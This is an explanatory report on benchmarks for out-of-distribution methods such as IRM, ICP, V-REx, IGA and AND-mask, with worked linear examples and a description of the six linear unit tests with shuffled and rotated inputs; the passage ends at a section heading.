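# Benchmarks for testing whether out-of-distribution methods recover invariant mechanisms

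## What it means to recover an invariant mechanism

Out-of-distribution (OOD) generalization means predicting well on data from conditions unlike those of training. Ordinary training, or empirical risk minimization (ERM), pools the training data and minimizes the average error, so the model uses any pattern that predicts, including those that hold only because of how the data were collected. Several families of methods instead use training data from more than one set of conditions and look for relationships that hold in all of them and may also hold in new conditions. The best known of these methods is invariant risk minimization (IRM). A related field, causal representation learning, tries to recover hidden causal variables from raw data such as images. Benchmarks for these methods are meant to test whether they find the stable relationships or merely score well.

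The usual example is a training set in which most photographs of cows show green pasture and most photographs of camels show desert. A neural network can reach a low training error by labelling green landscapes "cow" and beige ones "camel", but it will then fail on a cow standing on a beach. The colour of the ground predicted the animal in the training photographs because of where they were taken, whereas a cow has the same shape wherever it is photographed.

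### Environments and valid interventions

An environment is a set of conditions under which data is collected, such as a country, a hospital, a year or a laboratory setting. In *Invariant Risk Minimization*, Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) imagine one environment in which 80% of the cows stand on pasture and another in which 90% do. This change is useful because it shows that the link between cows and grass is not fixed. Standard practice discards this information by shuffling data from different environments together. The makers of the MNIST dataset, for example, shuffled handwritten digits that came from different writers under different conditions.

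Training data usually covers only a small part of the environments that matter. In *Invariance, Causality and Robustness*, Bühlmann (2018) gives the example of a model that is trained on data from ten countries and has to work in all the others. Success can't be guaranteed unless the new environments share something with the old ones, and causal models are one way to specify what they share.

A structural equation model is a list of equations, one per variable, each giving the variable as a function of its direct causes and an independent noise term. The equations have a direction, so in Y ← X + noise, changing X changes Y, but setting Y to some value does not change X. An intervention replaces one or more equations, for instance by holding a variable at zero or making its noise larger, and each intervention produces a new environment.

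If an intervention can arbitrarily change the equation for the target, old data can't be used to predict the target afterward. The theory therefore considers only "valid" interventions. *Linear unit-tests for invariance discovery* (Aubin, Słowik and colleagues, 2021) uses a short definition, under which an intervention is valid if it leaves the expected value of the target given its direct causes unchanged. Arjovsky and colleagues add two technical conditions: the causal graph must stay free of cycles, and the variance of the target given its causes must stay within a finite range. Bühlmann has a stricter requirement, that the target's noise have the same distribution in every environment. The looser definition allows some environments to be noisier than others, which seems realistic and is necessary for the example below.

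An invariant mechanism is a relationship between a target and its causes that stays the same in every environment considered. An invariant feature is an input whose relationship to the target is the same in every environment. A spurious feature predicts the target in training, but its relationship to the target changes between environments. All three definitions depend on which environments are considered, and this causes most of the problems discussed later in this section.

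### A worked example with three variables

Arjovsky and colleagues introduced a small regression problem that fits on a few lines. In the notation of Lopez-Paz (2026), in *Against All Likelihood*, it reads:

- X1 ← noise with variance e²
- Y ← X1 + noise with variance e²
- X2 ← Y + noise with variance 1

All the noise terms are independent with mean zero, and the number e sets the environment. X1 causes Y, and Y causes X2. The task is to predict Y as α1·X1 + α2·X2 with the smallest mean squared error.

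The least-squares weights depend only on variances and covariances, which follow from the equations. X1 has variance e², Y has 2e² and X2 has 2e² + 1. The covariance is e² between X1 and Y, 2e² between X2 and Y, and e² between X1 and X2.

For a single input, the best weight is its covariance with Y divided by its variance. This weight is e²/e² = 1 for X1 alone and 2e²/(2e² + 1) = e²/(e² + 1/2) for X2 alone.

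With both inputs, the weights have to satisfy two equations at once:

- α1·e² + α2·e² = e²
- α1·e² + α2·(2e² + 1) = 2e²

Subtracting the first from the second leaves α2·(e² + 1) = e². So α2 = e²/(e² + 1), and since the two weights sum to 1, α1 = 1/(e² + 1).

| Regression | Weight | At e² = 1 | At e² = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| X1 alone | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| X2 alone | e²/(e² + 1/2) | 0.67 | 0.89 |
| Both, weight on X1 | 1/(e² + 1) | 0.50 | 0.20 |
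| Both, weight on X2 | e²/(e² + 1) | 0.50 | 0.80 |

Only the regression on X1 alone keeps the same weight. The weights in the other regressions change because X2 is Y plus noise of fixed size. As Y becomes noisier, X1 predicts it less well and X2 predicts it relatively better.

The invariant regression is also the least accurate of the three in both environments. Its mean squared error is e², which is 1 in one environment and 4 in the other. Using both inputs reduces the error to 0.5 and 0.8. Pooling the environments does not help, because ERM on an equal mix of the two gives the same weights as it would with e² = 2.5, including 0.71 on X2. Recovering the invariant regression therefore means accepting a higher training error. Invariance alone is not enough, since a model that always predicts zero is perfectly invariant here but useless.

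More varied training data can weaken a shortcut without removing it. *Stabilizing Variable Selection and Regression* (Pfister, Williams et al., 2019) works through a similar problem, in which all noise variances are 1 and each environment adds its own constant to X2. If those constants have variance V across the training environments, pooled least squares gives X2 a weight of 1/(2 + V). The weight falls from 0.5 when V is 0 to 0.1 when V is 8, but it never reaches zero. The remaining weight causes systematic error when a new environment shifts X2 by an unfamiliar amount.

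### Three claims that are easy to confuse

Someone who reports success on a problem like this might be claiming that the model predicts well in a new environment, that it relies only on invariant features, or that it has found the causes of the target. These claims are easy to confuse because they can coincide. Arjovsky and colleagues state that they do so over the set of all environments that valid interventions can produce, where the predictor with the lowest worst-case error is the invariant one and uses only the target's direct causes. This holds in the example because a valid intervention may set X2 to a million, and then even a tiny weight on X2 causes an enormous error. Bühlmann gives a linear version, in which minimizing the worst-case error over arbitrarily strong perturbations yields the causal coefficients.

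An actual test has a handful of environments, usually with moderate changes between them, and there the claims separate.

A model can predict well in a new environment without being invariant. The shortcut model, fitted on both inputs at e² = 4 with weights 0.2 and 0.8, has an error of 0.04e² + 0.64 in a new environment, while the model that uses X1 alone has an error of e². The shortcut model's error is lower at e² = 1 (0.68 against 1) but much higher at e² = 0.1 (0.64 against 0.1). Neither model has changed, so the ranking reflects the choice of test environment.

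Something similar seems to happen with real data. Nastl and Hardt, in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, compared models on 16 prediction tasks from areas such as health, employment and education. In every task, models with access to all the features were more accurate in new domains than models restricted to features that the researchers judged to be causes. They take this as a sign that the theory's assumptions rarely hold in such data, not as a refutation of the theory. Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, re-examined three of the tasks and found that many of the non-causal features had hardly changed their relationship to the target, while several of the supposedly causal ones had. They also ran a small simulation with one causal input and several non-causal ones. The model using all inputs did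 better when the non-causal relationships stayed the same at test time, but the causal model did better when the researchers flipped the sign of those relationships.

A set of inputs can be invariant even if some of them are not causes of Y. If the noise in Y always has variance 1 in the three-variable example, and only the variance of X1 differs between environments, the regression on both inputs has weights 0.5 and 0.5 everywhere. X2 is still an effect of Y, but including it is safe because the noise in Y and X2 is the same in every environment. Invariance is a property of the whole set, since the weight on X2 would still change if it were the only input. Pfister and colleagues call the best invariant set the "stable blanket". It contains the direct causes and may contain other variables, and they prove that it gives the lowest squared error among regressions that carry over to new environments.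 A method that keeps X2 here therefore works as a predictor, and would be wrong only if someone read its chosen inputs as a list of causes.

A worse problem with the original example is that no amount of data from environments like these can show that X1 is a cause. Suppose instead that Y comes first, with variance 2e², and causes X1, so that X1 ← Y/2 + noise with variance e²/2. With Gaussian noise, this reversed system produces exactly the same distribution of X1, Y and X2 for every value of e. The weight on X1 is still 1 in every environment, even though X1 now causes nothing. Aubin and colleagues include a similar problem among their six linear tests. A coin flip decides the label, the inputs are generated from the label, and, as they point out, the best worst-case predictor is not a causal one.

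According to Bühlmann, direct causes give an invariant relationship almost immediately from the definitions. Inferring causes from invariance generally requires either a great many environments or extra assumptions about the form of the equations or the noise.

A model that uses only the observed causes of a target may be neither invariant nor especially accurate, because datasets rarely record every cause. *Environment-Adaptive Covariate Selection* (Zuo and Wang, 2026) studies a target Y ← C1 + C2 + noise, where C1 is unobserved, and an observed proxy X ← C1 − C2 + noise, which does not cause Y. Both causes and all the noise terms start with variance 1. If the mean of C1 shifts in a new environment, the relationship between Y and C2 shifts too, even though the mechanism that produces Y is unchanged. In the original system, a model that uses only C2 has a squared error of 2, and adding the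 proxy lowers it to 1.5. The proxy can make predictions worse only when something disturbs it directly. If a new environment adds noise to X, a model fitted with the proxy on the original system loses its advantage once the variance of that noise exceeds 2.

### What a test has to add

At e² = 2/3, the model with weights 0.2 and 0.8 and the model that uses X1 alone have exactly the same error, 0.67, so the error alone cannot show which model used the shortcut. Classification has the same difficulty. Lopez-Paz notes that a bare label reveals little about whether the classifier relied on an invariant mechanism or a spurious one. For example, a classifier can correctly label a photograph of a cow on grass by recognizing either the cow or the grass.

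One remedy is to change only the spurious feature. Aubin and colleagues shuffle the spurious features across test examples, which keeps their overall distribution but breaks their link to the target. In the three-variable example at e² = 1, shuffling X2 leaves the error of the X1 model at 1 and raises the error of the shortcut model from 0.68 to 3.56. After shuffling, only a model that ignores X2 can reach the minimum error.

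A poor score after shuffling is harder to interpret than a good one. A model that always predicts zero also avoids the shortcut, X2, but it has learned nothing and its error is 2. This is a reason to compare the learned weights with the true ones where both are available. In their synthetic experiments, Arjovsky and colleagues report separately how far the weights on the causal inputs are from the truth and how much weight remains on the non-causal inputs. A deep network trained on images has no such weights to read off, so tests of it have to rely more on controlled changes to the input.

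Shuffling also cannot show whether a model has found causes, because it gives the same results in the original example and in the reversed one, where Y produces X1. To find out, the tester must either have written the equations or be able to set X1 directly and see whether Y changes.

Datasets of natural shifts usually have neither a known mechanism nor a controlled change. They can still expose a shortcut if the shift happens to break it badly enough. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (Salaudeen, Chiou et al., 2025) derives conditions under which this happens, and most of the leading datasets it audits do not appear to meet them.

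## The methods being tested and what each one treats as invariant

A method that searches for invariant relationships must define precisely what stays the same across environments. The methods described here differ in whether they compare residuals, optimal classifiers, errors, gradients or the signs of gradients. These requirements conflict even in the three-variable example, where IRM recovers X1 but two of the other methods select the shortcut X2.

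All the methods start from examples of inputs and targets, grouped by environment. The risk R_e of a model is its average error in environment e. Information bottleneck methods, invariant-feature subspace recovery and causal representation learning work differently, so this report describes them later, with the tests that concern them.

### Empirical risk minimization

ERM ignores the environment labels and minimizes the average error over the pooled data. It does not require anything to be equal across environments. For a neural network, it minimizes the error by gradient descent. Each step computes how the error of each example would change with each parameter, averages these gradients, and moves the parameters slightly in the opposite direction. *Learning explanations that are hard to vary* (Parascandolo, Neitz et al., 2020) compares this averaging to a logical OR, because a pattern that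 helps in only one environment still contributes to the update.

Minimizing the error in the worst training environment has much the same weakness as minimizing the average error. Arjovsky and colleagues show that, under standard regularity conditions, the solution is also a stationary point of some weighted average of the training errors. In the three-variable example with e² = 1 and e² = 4, minimizing the worst-case error gives weights of 0.2 on X1 and 0.8 on X2, the same as the shortcut model fitted to the noisier environment.

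### Invariant causal prediction: equal residuals

Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, introduced a method whose goal is to identify causes, with prediction as a means to that end. Invariant causal prediction (ICP) takes a list of candidate inputs and a significance level, such as 5%, and works in three steps:

1. For every subset of the inputs, including the empty one, regress Y on that subset.
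2. Test whether one regression fits all environments, with the same weights and the same distribution of residuals (the differences between actual and predicted values). Discard the subset if the test rejects this.
3. Return the inputs that belong to every remaining subset, with confidence intervals for their weights.

Peters and colleagues offer two versions of the test. One fits the regression on all environments but one and checks whether its errors in the remaining environment are larger than chance would explain. The other fits one regression to the pooled data and compares the residuals' means and variances across environments. According to *Efficient Identification of Direct Causal Parents via Invariance and Minimum Error Testing* (Nguyen and Sabuncu, 2024), people usually choose the pooled version because it is faster.

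The intersection in step 3 does real work. Take the variant of the three-variable example in which the noise in Y and X2 always has variance 1 and only the variance of X1 changes, from 1 to 4. With plenty of data, ICP reaches these verdicts:

| Subset | Weights in the two environments | Residual variance | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | none | 2 and 5 | Reject |
| X1 | 1 and 1 | 1 and 1 | Accept |
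| X2 | 0.67 and 0.83 | 0.67 and 0.83 | Reject |
| X1 and X2 | 0.5, 0.5 in both | 0.5 and 0.5 | Accept |

Two subsets pass, and X1 is the only input they share, so ICP returns X1. The stable blanket would include X2 as well.

Unlike the other methods, ICP guarantees at most a 5% probability of including a non-cause in its output when it uses a 5% test. Its output is the intersection of the sets the test accepts, so if the test accepts the true set of causes, the output can't contain anything outside that set. The test wrongly rejects the true set at most 5% of the time. The guarantee assumes that no intervention acts on Y itself and, in the basic version, that no hidden variable influences both Y and its causes.

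Peters and colleagues applied the idea to experiments that knocked out genes in yeast. The activity of one gene, YMR321C, varied more in the knockout data than in the ordinary data, so the empty subset failed. Once they accounted for the activity of a second gene, YPL273W, the difference was no longer significant. That makes the second gene a plausible cause, though ICP would return it only if every accepted subset contained it.

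Because of this caution, ICP often returns nothing. With a single environment, the empty subset always passes, so the intersection is empty. Nguyen and Sabuncu point out that the intersection is also empty when two subsets with no input in common both pass, and that ICP is guaranteed to find all the causes only if the environments disturb every variable except Y. ICP also takes a lot of computation, since 20 inputs already have more than a million subsets. Nguyen and Sabuncu's variant searches for the invariant subset with the smallest prediction error, after excluding subsets that contain effects of Y.

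### Invariant risk minimization: one optimal classifier

ICP needs inputs that could sensibly be causes, and a single pixel isn't one. IRM therefore learns its own features. It splits the model into a representation Φ, which turns the raw input into features, and a classifier w, which turns the features into a prediction. Arjovsky and colleagues call w a classifier even in regression problems. IRM then solves a problem with two levels:

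minimize Σ_e R_e(w∘Φ) over Φ and w,

subject to: for every training environment e, no other classifier on top of Φ has a lower risk than w.

The outer level minimizes total error, and the inner level limits the choice to representations for which the same classifier w is optimal in every environment. For squared error and cross-entropy, with no restriction on the form of w, the average value of Y given the features must therefore be the same in every environment. The spread of Y around that average may differ, which makes IRM more permissive than ICP.

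In the three-variable example with e² = 1 and 4, if Φ keeps X2, with or without X1, the best weights differ between environments, which violates IRM's constraint. A representation that always outputs zero satisfies the constraint but has a large error, so IRM selects X1.

The difficulty is computational. Checking one candidate representation requires solving a separate training problem in each environment, and a neural network goes through an enormous number of candidates during training.

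### IRMv1: a penalty in place of the constraint

IRMv1 replaces the inner problem with a penalty suited to gradient descent. Penalizing the distance between w and the best classifier in each environment would work badly, because that distance grows without bound as Φ comes close to removing X2 and drops to zero only when X2 is gone completely. If Φ shrinks X2 to a hundredth of its size, the best classifiers in the example multiply it by 50 and 80 to compensate.

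Arjovsky and colleagues instead measure how far w is from satisfying the equations that define a least-squares solution, which gives a smooth penalty. One loophole remains, because a model can shrink Φ and enlarge w by the same factor, which leaves its predictions unchanged but reduces the penalty. They close it by fixing w at the number 1 and letting Φ be the whole predictor. The result is

minimize Σ_e [ R_e(Φ) + λ · ‖∇_{w|w=1} R_e(w·Φ)‖² ] over Φ.

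The gradient in the second term measures how the error in environment e would change if all the model's outputs were multiplied by a number slightly different from 1. It is zero when rescaling the outputs would not help. IRMv1 adds the squared gradients, weighted by a chosen penalty strength λ, to the training error and returns Φ.

For the model that outputs X1, the gradient is zero in both environments. For the model that outputs X2, it is 2 in both, because a smaller multiplier would reduce the error. With λ = 0, the method is ERM. The weight on X2 goes to zero slowly as λ grows. At λ = 1000, the minimum in this example still has a weight of about 0.10 on X2 and 0.98 on X1. The objective is also non-convex, so the result can depend on where training starts.

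Even a penalty of exactly zero is not always enough. Koyama and Yamaguchi (2020), in *When can we formulate the Out-of-Distribution Generalization problem as an invariance problem?*, use a related example in which all the noise terms have variance 1 and the environment sets a multiplier m:

- X1 ← noise
- Y ← X1 + noise
- X2 ← m·Y + noise

If the training environments have m = 1 and m = 2, the model (X2 − X1)/2 has zero penalty in both and the same total error as X1, which is 2, so the objective scores the two models equally. Adding a third environment with m = 3 rules out (X2 − X1)/2, because its penalty there is not zero. For linear problems, Arjovsky and colleagues can guarantee that invariance carries over to new environments only if the number of training environments grows with the number of inputs, though they found that two were often enough in practice.

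### Risk extrapolation: equal errors

*Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* (Krueger et al., 2020) builds on the observation that if a model's error changes between training environments, it will probably change further when conditions move further in the same direction. Suppose a model has errors of 1 and 4 in two environments. Weighting the worse environment by 2 and the better one by −1 gives 7, an estimate of the error if conditions shifted by the same amount again. One version of the method minimizes the largest such estimate.

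The version they found simpler and more stable is V-REx. It computes the risk in each environment and minimizes

Σ_e R_e + β · Var(R_1, …, R_m),

where m is here the number of environments. With β = 0 this is ERM, and as β grows the risks have to become equal. Training may then raise the error in the easiest environment, since that is one way to close the gap. V-REx does not split the model into a representation and a classifier, and it returns an ordinary predictor.

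Equal errors can also be a coincidence. In Koyama and Yamaguchi's example with multipliers of 1 and 2, the model (X1 + X2)/2 has an error of 0.5 in both environments. V-REx selects it over X1, which has an error of 1 in both. At a multiplier of 3, the mixed model does worse than X1, with an error of 1.5. For any model that uses X2, the error is a quadratic function of the multiplier, so it can take the same value at no more than two multipliers. With a third training environment, only models that ignore X2 can have equal errors. Krueger and colleagues use the same reasoning in a theorem that equal risks identify the causal weights in a linear system if the training data includes three distinct interventions on each input.

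They also assume that Y is equally noisy for all inputs. V-REx cannot distinguish a badly fitted environment from an inherently noisy one, so it may make predictions worse everywhere to match the noisy one. Xie, Ye and colleagues (2020), in *Risk Variance Penalization*, argue that the method's motivation lacked theoretical support, and propose a slightly modified penalty with a rule for choosing its strength.

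### IGA and AND-mask: equal gradients and equal signs

Inter-environmental gradient alignment (IGA) compares the environments' gradients with respect to all of the model's parameters. Koyama and Yamaguchi consider adapting a model to each environment with one step of gradient descent. If the gradients are equal, every environment produces the same adapted model. IGA therefore penalizes the variance of each gradient component across environments, summed over all components. Its objective adds this penalty to the average error after one step along the average gradient, and IGA returns the model produced by that step.

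The gradients must be equal across environments but can be nonzero. In Koyama and Yamaguchi's example, they match only at the model 2·X1, which predicts twice the correct value. The average gradient there changes only the weight on X1, so a step of the right size gives the correct model, X1. The method is also hard to use on large datasets, because small batches give noisy gradients and the noise looks like a difference between environments. Koyama and Yamaguchi had to use all the data at every step, and say this kept them from applying IGA to larger image datasets such as CIFAR-10 or ImageNet.

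AND-mask compares only the directions of the gradients. At each step it:

1. computes a separate gradient for each environment;
2. counts, for each parameter, how many environments have a positive gradient and how many a negative one;
3. applies the ordinary average gradient to the parameters on which enough environments agree, and leaves the others unchanged.

A threshold τ between 0 and 1 sets how much agreement is enough. With ten environments and τ = 0.8, at least nine must have the same sign.

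Parascandolo and colleagues explain the idea with two second-hand books of chess puzzles. One has arrows marking the right moves, and the other has handwritten solutions. A student could learn to follow arrows from the first book and to read handwriting from the second, but only learning chess helps with both. They also prove that if gradients are pure noise, the expected squared size of the masked update shrinks exponentially with the number of environments, while that of the ordinary average shrinks only in inverse proportion to that number.

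AND-mask compares gradient signs separately for each parameter, so its updates depend on the coordinates used for the inputs. If two environments have gradients (1, 3) and (1, −3), they agree on the first parameter, and AND-mask updates it. Rotating the coordinates by 45 degrees changes the gradients to roughly (2.8, 1.4) and (−1.4, −2.8). They then disagree on both parameters and training stops, even though the gradients still share a direction. *SAND-mask* (2021) describes such "dead zones" as a drawback of masking that depends on the choice of threshold, and proposes a modified mask to avoid them.

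### The requirements applied to one problem

The original three-variable example, in which the noise in Y changes, clearly distinguishes these methods. The table gives three models' values in the environments e² = 1 and e² = 4. The gradient for the weight on X1 is zero in every case, so the table shows only the gradient for the weight on X2.

| Model | Error | Best multiplier for the output | Gradient for the weight on X2 |
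|---|---|---|---|
| X1 | 1 and 4 | 1 and 1 | −2 and −8 |
| X2 | 1 and 1 | 0.67 and 0.89 | 2 and 2 |
| ERM on both: 0.29·X1 + 0.71·X2 | 0.59 and 0.84 | 0.85 and 1.05 | 0.86 and −0.86 |

IRM chooses X1, the only one of the three with the same best multiplier in both environments. V-REx does not choose X1 at any β, because X1 has both the highest total error and the largest difference in error between environments. When β is very large, V-REx chooses X2. IGA's gradients also match only at X2, and after the adaptation step IGA returns about 0.83·X2.

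ICP rejects all four subsets, including the correct one, so it has no accepted subsets to intersect. If AND-mask starts at X1 and requires full agreement, both gradients for the weight on X2 are negative, and the method increases that weight until it reaches 0.5. It would stop at any model whose weights sum to 1 and whose weight on X2 is between 0.5 and 0.8.

This is because the error of X1 consists entirely of the noise in Y, which the environments change. The error of X2 is its own measurement noise, which is fixed. If the environments had changed the noise in X2 instead, the error of X1 would have been constant and the error of X2 would have varied. Each method therefore assumes something about what may differ between environments. ICP follows the strict definition of a valid intervention, which requires the noise in Y to keep the same distribution, while IRM follows the looser one.

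Full-size experiments show a similar split. Krueger and colleagues report that IRM succeeds and V-REx does poorly on linear problems where the noise in Y varies by environment. They also find that V-REx does better than IRM when the training environments differ in how often each kind of input appears. A benchmark can therefore favour either method, depending on how its environments differ.

### How IRM stands in 2026

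IRM inspired many of the later methods, but it has not displaced ERM. Lopez-Paz, one of its four authors, wrote in November 2026 that the evidence for it as a superior alternative "was limited". He cites three critical papers and gives two main reasons. The first is that labels contain too little information to identify a mechanism, since each example supplies only a few bits. The second is that the two-level problem is non-convex and hard to compute, so researchers had to use approximations such as IRMv1. He adds that any real training set contains only some of the relevant environments and a finite number of examples from each.

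One of the three papers, *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (2020) by Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, shows that the penalty can fail badly. The paper constructs a model that matches the ideal invariant predictor on nearly all the training data and the ERM solution on the rest. Its penalty is tiny because the rest is such a small share of the data. If the test data lies far enough from the training data, the model behaves like the ERM solution on almost all of it.

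This supports Lopez-Paz's second reason more directly than the first. IRM solves the three-variable example, whose targets are equally simple, when given suitable environments. The shortage of information in labels is still a plausible explanation, but the number and variety of environments may matter at least as much.

Wang, Lai and Zhong (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization for Total Variation Based Invariant Risk Minimization*, use absolute gradients in the penalty and train its strength, λ, along with the model instead of fixing it in advance. They report better results than an earlier version of their approach in most situations. They compare methods within the IRM family, so their results do not by themselves answer the doubts about IRM and ERM.

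Lopez-Paz still holds to the principle, the subject of his 2026 book *The Invariance Principle*, but he now suggests applying it to language models. A model would answer the same question in several contexts, such as the perspectives of different medical specialists, and then extract what the answers have in common. He expects written reasoning to expose shortcuts that a label alone would hide, provided the reasoning is faithful to how the model reached its answer. The proposal is still a sketch without experiments.

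## How the six linear unit tests are built and scored

The ranking of these methods depends on how the environments differ, so it helps to run them all on the same small problems. Aubin and colleagues published six such problems and called them "unit tests", a programmers' term for short checks on single pieces of code. Three of the five authors, Arjovsky, Bottou and Lopez-Paz, had also helped invent IRM.

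The suite consists of three problems and a scrambled copy of each. Every input is a list of ten numbers, five invariant features and five spurious ones. By default there are three environments with 10,000 examples each, and every method fits a linear model.

| Problem | Target | Invariant features | Spurious features | What differs between environments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example 1 | A number | Causes of the target | Effects of the target | How noisy the causes and the target are |
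| Example 2 | Cow or camel | The animal (a weak signal) | The background (a strong signal) | How often the background matches the animal, and the share of cows |
| Example 3 | One of two classes | A small difference between the classes | A large difference between the classes | The direction of the large difference |

The scrambled copies are Examples 1s, 2s and 3s. Aubin and colleagues also vary the number of environments from two to ten and, separately, the number of spurious features. The correct solution always uses only the invariant features.

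### The shuffled test split

Each environment has a training set, a validation set and a test set, all generated from the problem's equations. The test set is then shuffled as described earlier. Wang, Si and colleagues (2022), who reuse the suite in *Provable Domain Generalization via Invariant-Feature Subspace Recovery*, specify that the shuffling is done within each environment. A test example therefore keeps its own target and invariant features but gets the spurious features of another example from the same environment. In Example 2, for instance, a cow on grass may be given the sand background of a camel.

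For squared error, a short calculation shows why this works. In the three-variable example, shuffling makes X2 independent of both X1 and Y. Since all the variables have mean zero, the error of the model α1·X1 + α2·X2 becomes

E[(Y − α1·X1)²] + α2² · Var(X2).

The second term is never negative, so a model can reach the lowest error only if α2 is zero. For the shortcut model with weights 0.2 and 0.8, at e² = 1, the two terms are 1.64 and 1.92, which add up to the 3.56 found earlier. The lowest possible error is 1. Of the 2.56 excess, 1.92 comes from the noise that X2 now adds and 0.64 from putting too little weight on X1. The test score does not separate these two sources of error.

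The test is less strict for classification, where only the predicted label counts. Suppose a classifier adds up evidence and predicts by the sign of the total. If the invariant features contribute +2 or −2 and the spurious ones +0.5 or −0.5, shuffling the spurious features never changes the sign. The classifier then has the lowest possible error even though it gives them weight.

Parascandolo and colleagues had already used a similar method on a nonlinear problem. Their test data kept the invariant mechanism but made the shortcuts random. They also permuted the two groups of features in turn to see how much of a network's gradient came from each.

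Shuffling is only one way the spurious features can change. If their link to the target reversed instead, so that X2 ← −Y + noise, the shortcut model's error at e² = 1 would be 6.44 rather than 3.56. The shuffled score therefore measures how much a model depends on the spurious features, but it is a poor predictor of the model's error in other environments. It also doesn't measure how a model handles unfamiliar values of the invariant features, because shuffling leaves those features unchanged.

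The score also depends on which features the designers treat as spurious. In the earlier variant, where only the variance of X1 changes, the best invariant model was (X1 + X2)/2, with an error of 0.5 in both environments. Shuffling X2 raises its error to 2 in one environment and 3.5 in the other, so this model would fail the test even though it is the best choice for every environment of that kind. This does not happen in the suite, where the relationship between the target and the spurious features changes.

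A good score also does not mean that a method has found the causal graph. In Example 3, the invariant features are effects of the label.

### The Oracle and the training procedure

A shuffled error is hard to interpret without knowing how low it could be. Aubin and colleagues therefore include an Oracle, which is ERM trained on a version of the data where they randomize the spurious features in all three sets. Those features no longer predict anything, so using them would not lower the Oracle's error. The Oracle serves only as a reference, because randomizing the spurious features requires knowing which ones they are.

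The Oracle is still trained on finite data for a limited number of steps, so its error may not equal the theoretical minimum. This makes it a fairer reference than that minimum for methods trained in the same way. In Example 1, the Oracle's error also varies a lot between environments because the target is much noisier in some than in others, so a method's error means little unless it is compared with the Oracle's error in the same environment.

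For each method and problem, the procedure is as follows:

1. Draw 20 random settings of the hyperparameters, which are the choices that training does not learn, such as the strength of a penalty.
2. Train a model with each setting for 10,000 steps of Adam, a widely used form of gradient descent. Every step uses all the training data.
3. Keep the model with the lowest error on the validation sets, and report its error on the shuffled test sets.
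4. Repeat everything 50 times, with new data each time, to get error bars.

That makes 1,000 training runs per method and problem, or 30,000 for four methods and the Oracle on all six problems. So many runs are practical only because the problems are tiny. Using all the data at every step also avoids IGA's trouble with small batches. Step 3 is more questionable, because the spurious features still predict the target in the validation sets. A later section covers the consequences.

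### Scrambling

In the original problems, each coordinate is either invariant or spurious, so a method could succeed just by picking the right coordinates. The pixels of an image don't divide this way. To make the scrambled copies, Aubin and colleagues multiply every input by the same random rotation matrix in all environments.

A rotation of two coordinates by about 37 degrees gives round numbers:

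- Z1 = 0.8·X1 + 0.6·X2
- Z2 = −0.6·X1 + 0.8·X2

An example with X1 = 1 and X2 = 2 becomes Z1 = 2 and Z2 = 1, and the method receives only Z1 and Z2. No information is lost, because 0.8·Z1 − 0.6·Z2 gives back X1, here 1.6 − 0.6 = 1. The invariant predictor is still linear, but it now needs both coordinates, with the right weights. If the rotation differed between environments, the weights would too, and no single linear model could recover X1 in every environment.

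The shuffling has to come before the rotation, while some coordinates are still purely spurious. If the example above receives X2 = −3 from another example, its rotated coordinates change from (2, 1) to (−1, −3), but 0.8·Z1 − 0.6·Z2 is still 1.

### Why subset search fails on scrambled inputs

ICP chooses among subsets of the inputs, and after a rotation none of the subsets may be right. To see this, take a version of the three-variable example that suits ICP well. The noise in Y always has variance 1, while the variance of X1 and the variance of the noise in X2 both rise from 1 in environment A to 4 in environment B. Before the rotation, X1 alone has a weight of 1 and a residual variance of 1 in both environments. ICP accepts that subset, rejects the other three and returns X1. After the rotation, with plenty of data, it finds this:

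| Inputs used | Weights in A | Weights in B | Residual variance in A and B | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | none | none | 2 and 5 | Reject |
| Z1 | 0.75 | 0.64 | 0.51 and 1.01 | Reject |
| Z2 | 0.76 | 0.48 | 1.24 and 4.24 | Reject |
| Z1 and Z2 | 0.70 and 0.10 | 0.76 and −0.32 | 0.50 and 0.80 | Reject |

The invariant predictor has weights of 0.8 and −0.6 on Z1 and Z2. ICP doesn't find it because a regression on both coordinates has access to all of X2 and uses it. Peters and colleagues require the residual to be independent of every input in the subset. The invariant predictor fails that condition here because its residual is the noise in Y, which also affects X2.

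Aubin and colleagues leave ICP out of their comparison because scrambling requires a method to learn new features, and ICP only selects existing ones. Computing time is not the obstacle, since ten inputs have only 1,024 subsets.

### Methods that depend on the axes

AND-mask can learn weights for any linear combination of the inputs, so scrambling does not rule out success. But its updates depend on the coordinates. A rotation stopped it from learning in the earlier example, and a rotation can also make it learn the shortcut.

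Suppose the gradients for the weights on X1 and X2 are (−2, −2) in one environment and (−2, 1) in another. The environments agree about X1 and disagree about X2. If AND-mask requires full agreement, it raises only the weight on X1. In the rotated coordinates, the same gradients are (−2.8, −0.4) and (−1, 2). They agree about Z1, so AND-mask raises the weight on Z1, and Z1 contains X2. With a step size of 1, the weights on the original features change as follows:

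| Update | Change in weight on X1 | Change in weight on X2 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary average gradient | 2 | 0.5 |
| AND-mask, original coordinates | 2 | 0 |
| AND-mask, rotated coordinates | 1.52 | 1.14 |

After the rotation, this AND-mask step relies more on the shortcut than an ERM step does. IRMv1's penalty avoids this problem because it depends only on the model's outputs. The results fit this explanation. With more environments, AND-mask does well on Example 3 but very poorly on Example 3s, while scrambling makes no difference to IRMv1.

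The optimizer can also cause a gap between a problem and its scrambled copy. According to *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions* (2024), ordinary gradient descent follows the same path, only rotated, when the parameters are rotated, but Adam does not, because it scales the step for each parameter separately. In a matrix-fitting task from *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (2026), reordering the axes or flipping their signs made no difference to Adam beyond rounding error, but general rotations changed its parameters by up to 91% within 40 steps.

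This could matter a lot when the invariant signal is weak. Suppose the gradients for X1 and X2 are −1 and −100. Adam's first step moves every weight by the same amount, so X1 gains as much weight as X2. In the rotated coordinates, the gradients are −60.8 and −79.4, and equal steps on Z1 and Z2 give X2 seven times as much weight as X1. In Example 2, the invariant features are about a hundred times smaller than the spurious ones.

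Adam may therefore explain why IGA improves greatly on Example 2 as environments are added but not at all on Example 2s. IGA's penalty adds up gradient differences over all the weights, and a rotation leaves that sum unchanged. In Example 1, the optimization path should have little effect on ERM if training runs long enough, because squared error has a single minimum there.

### The results in 2021

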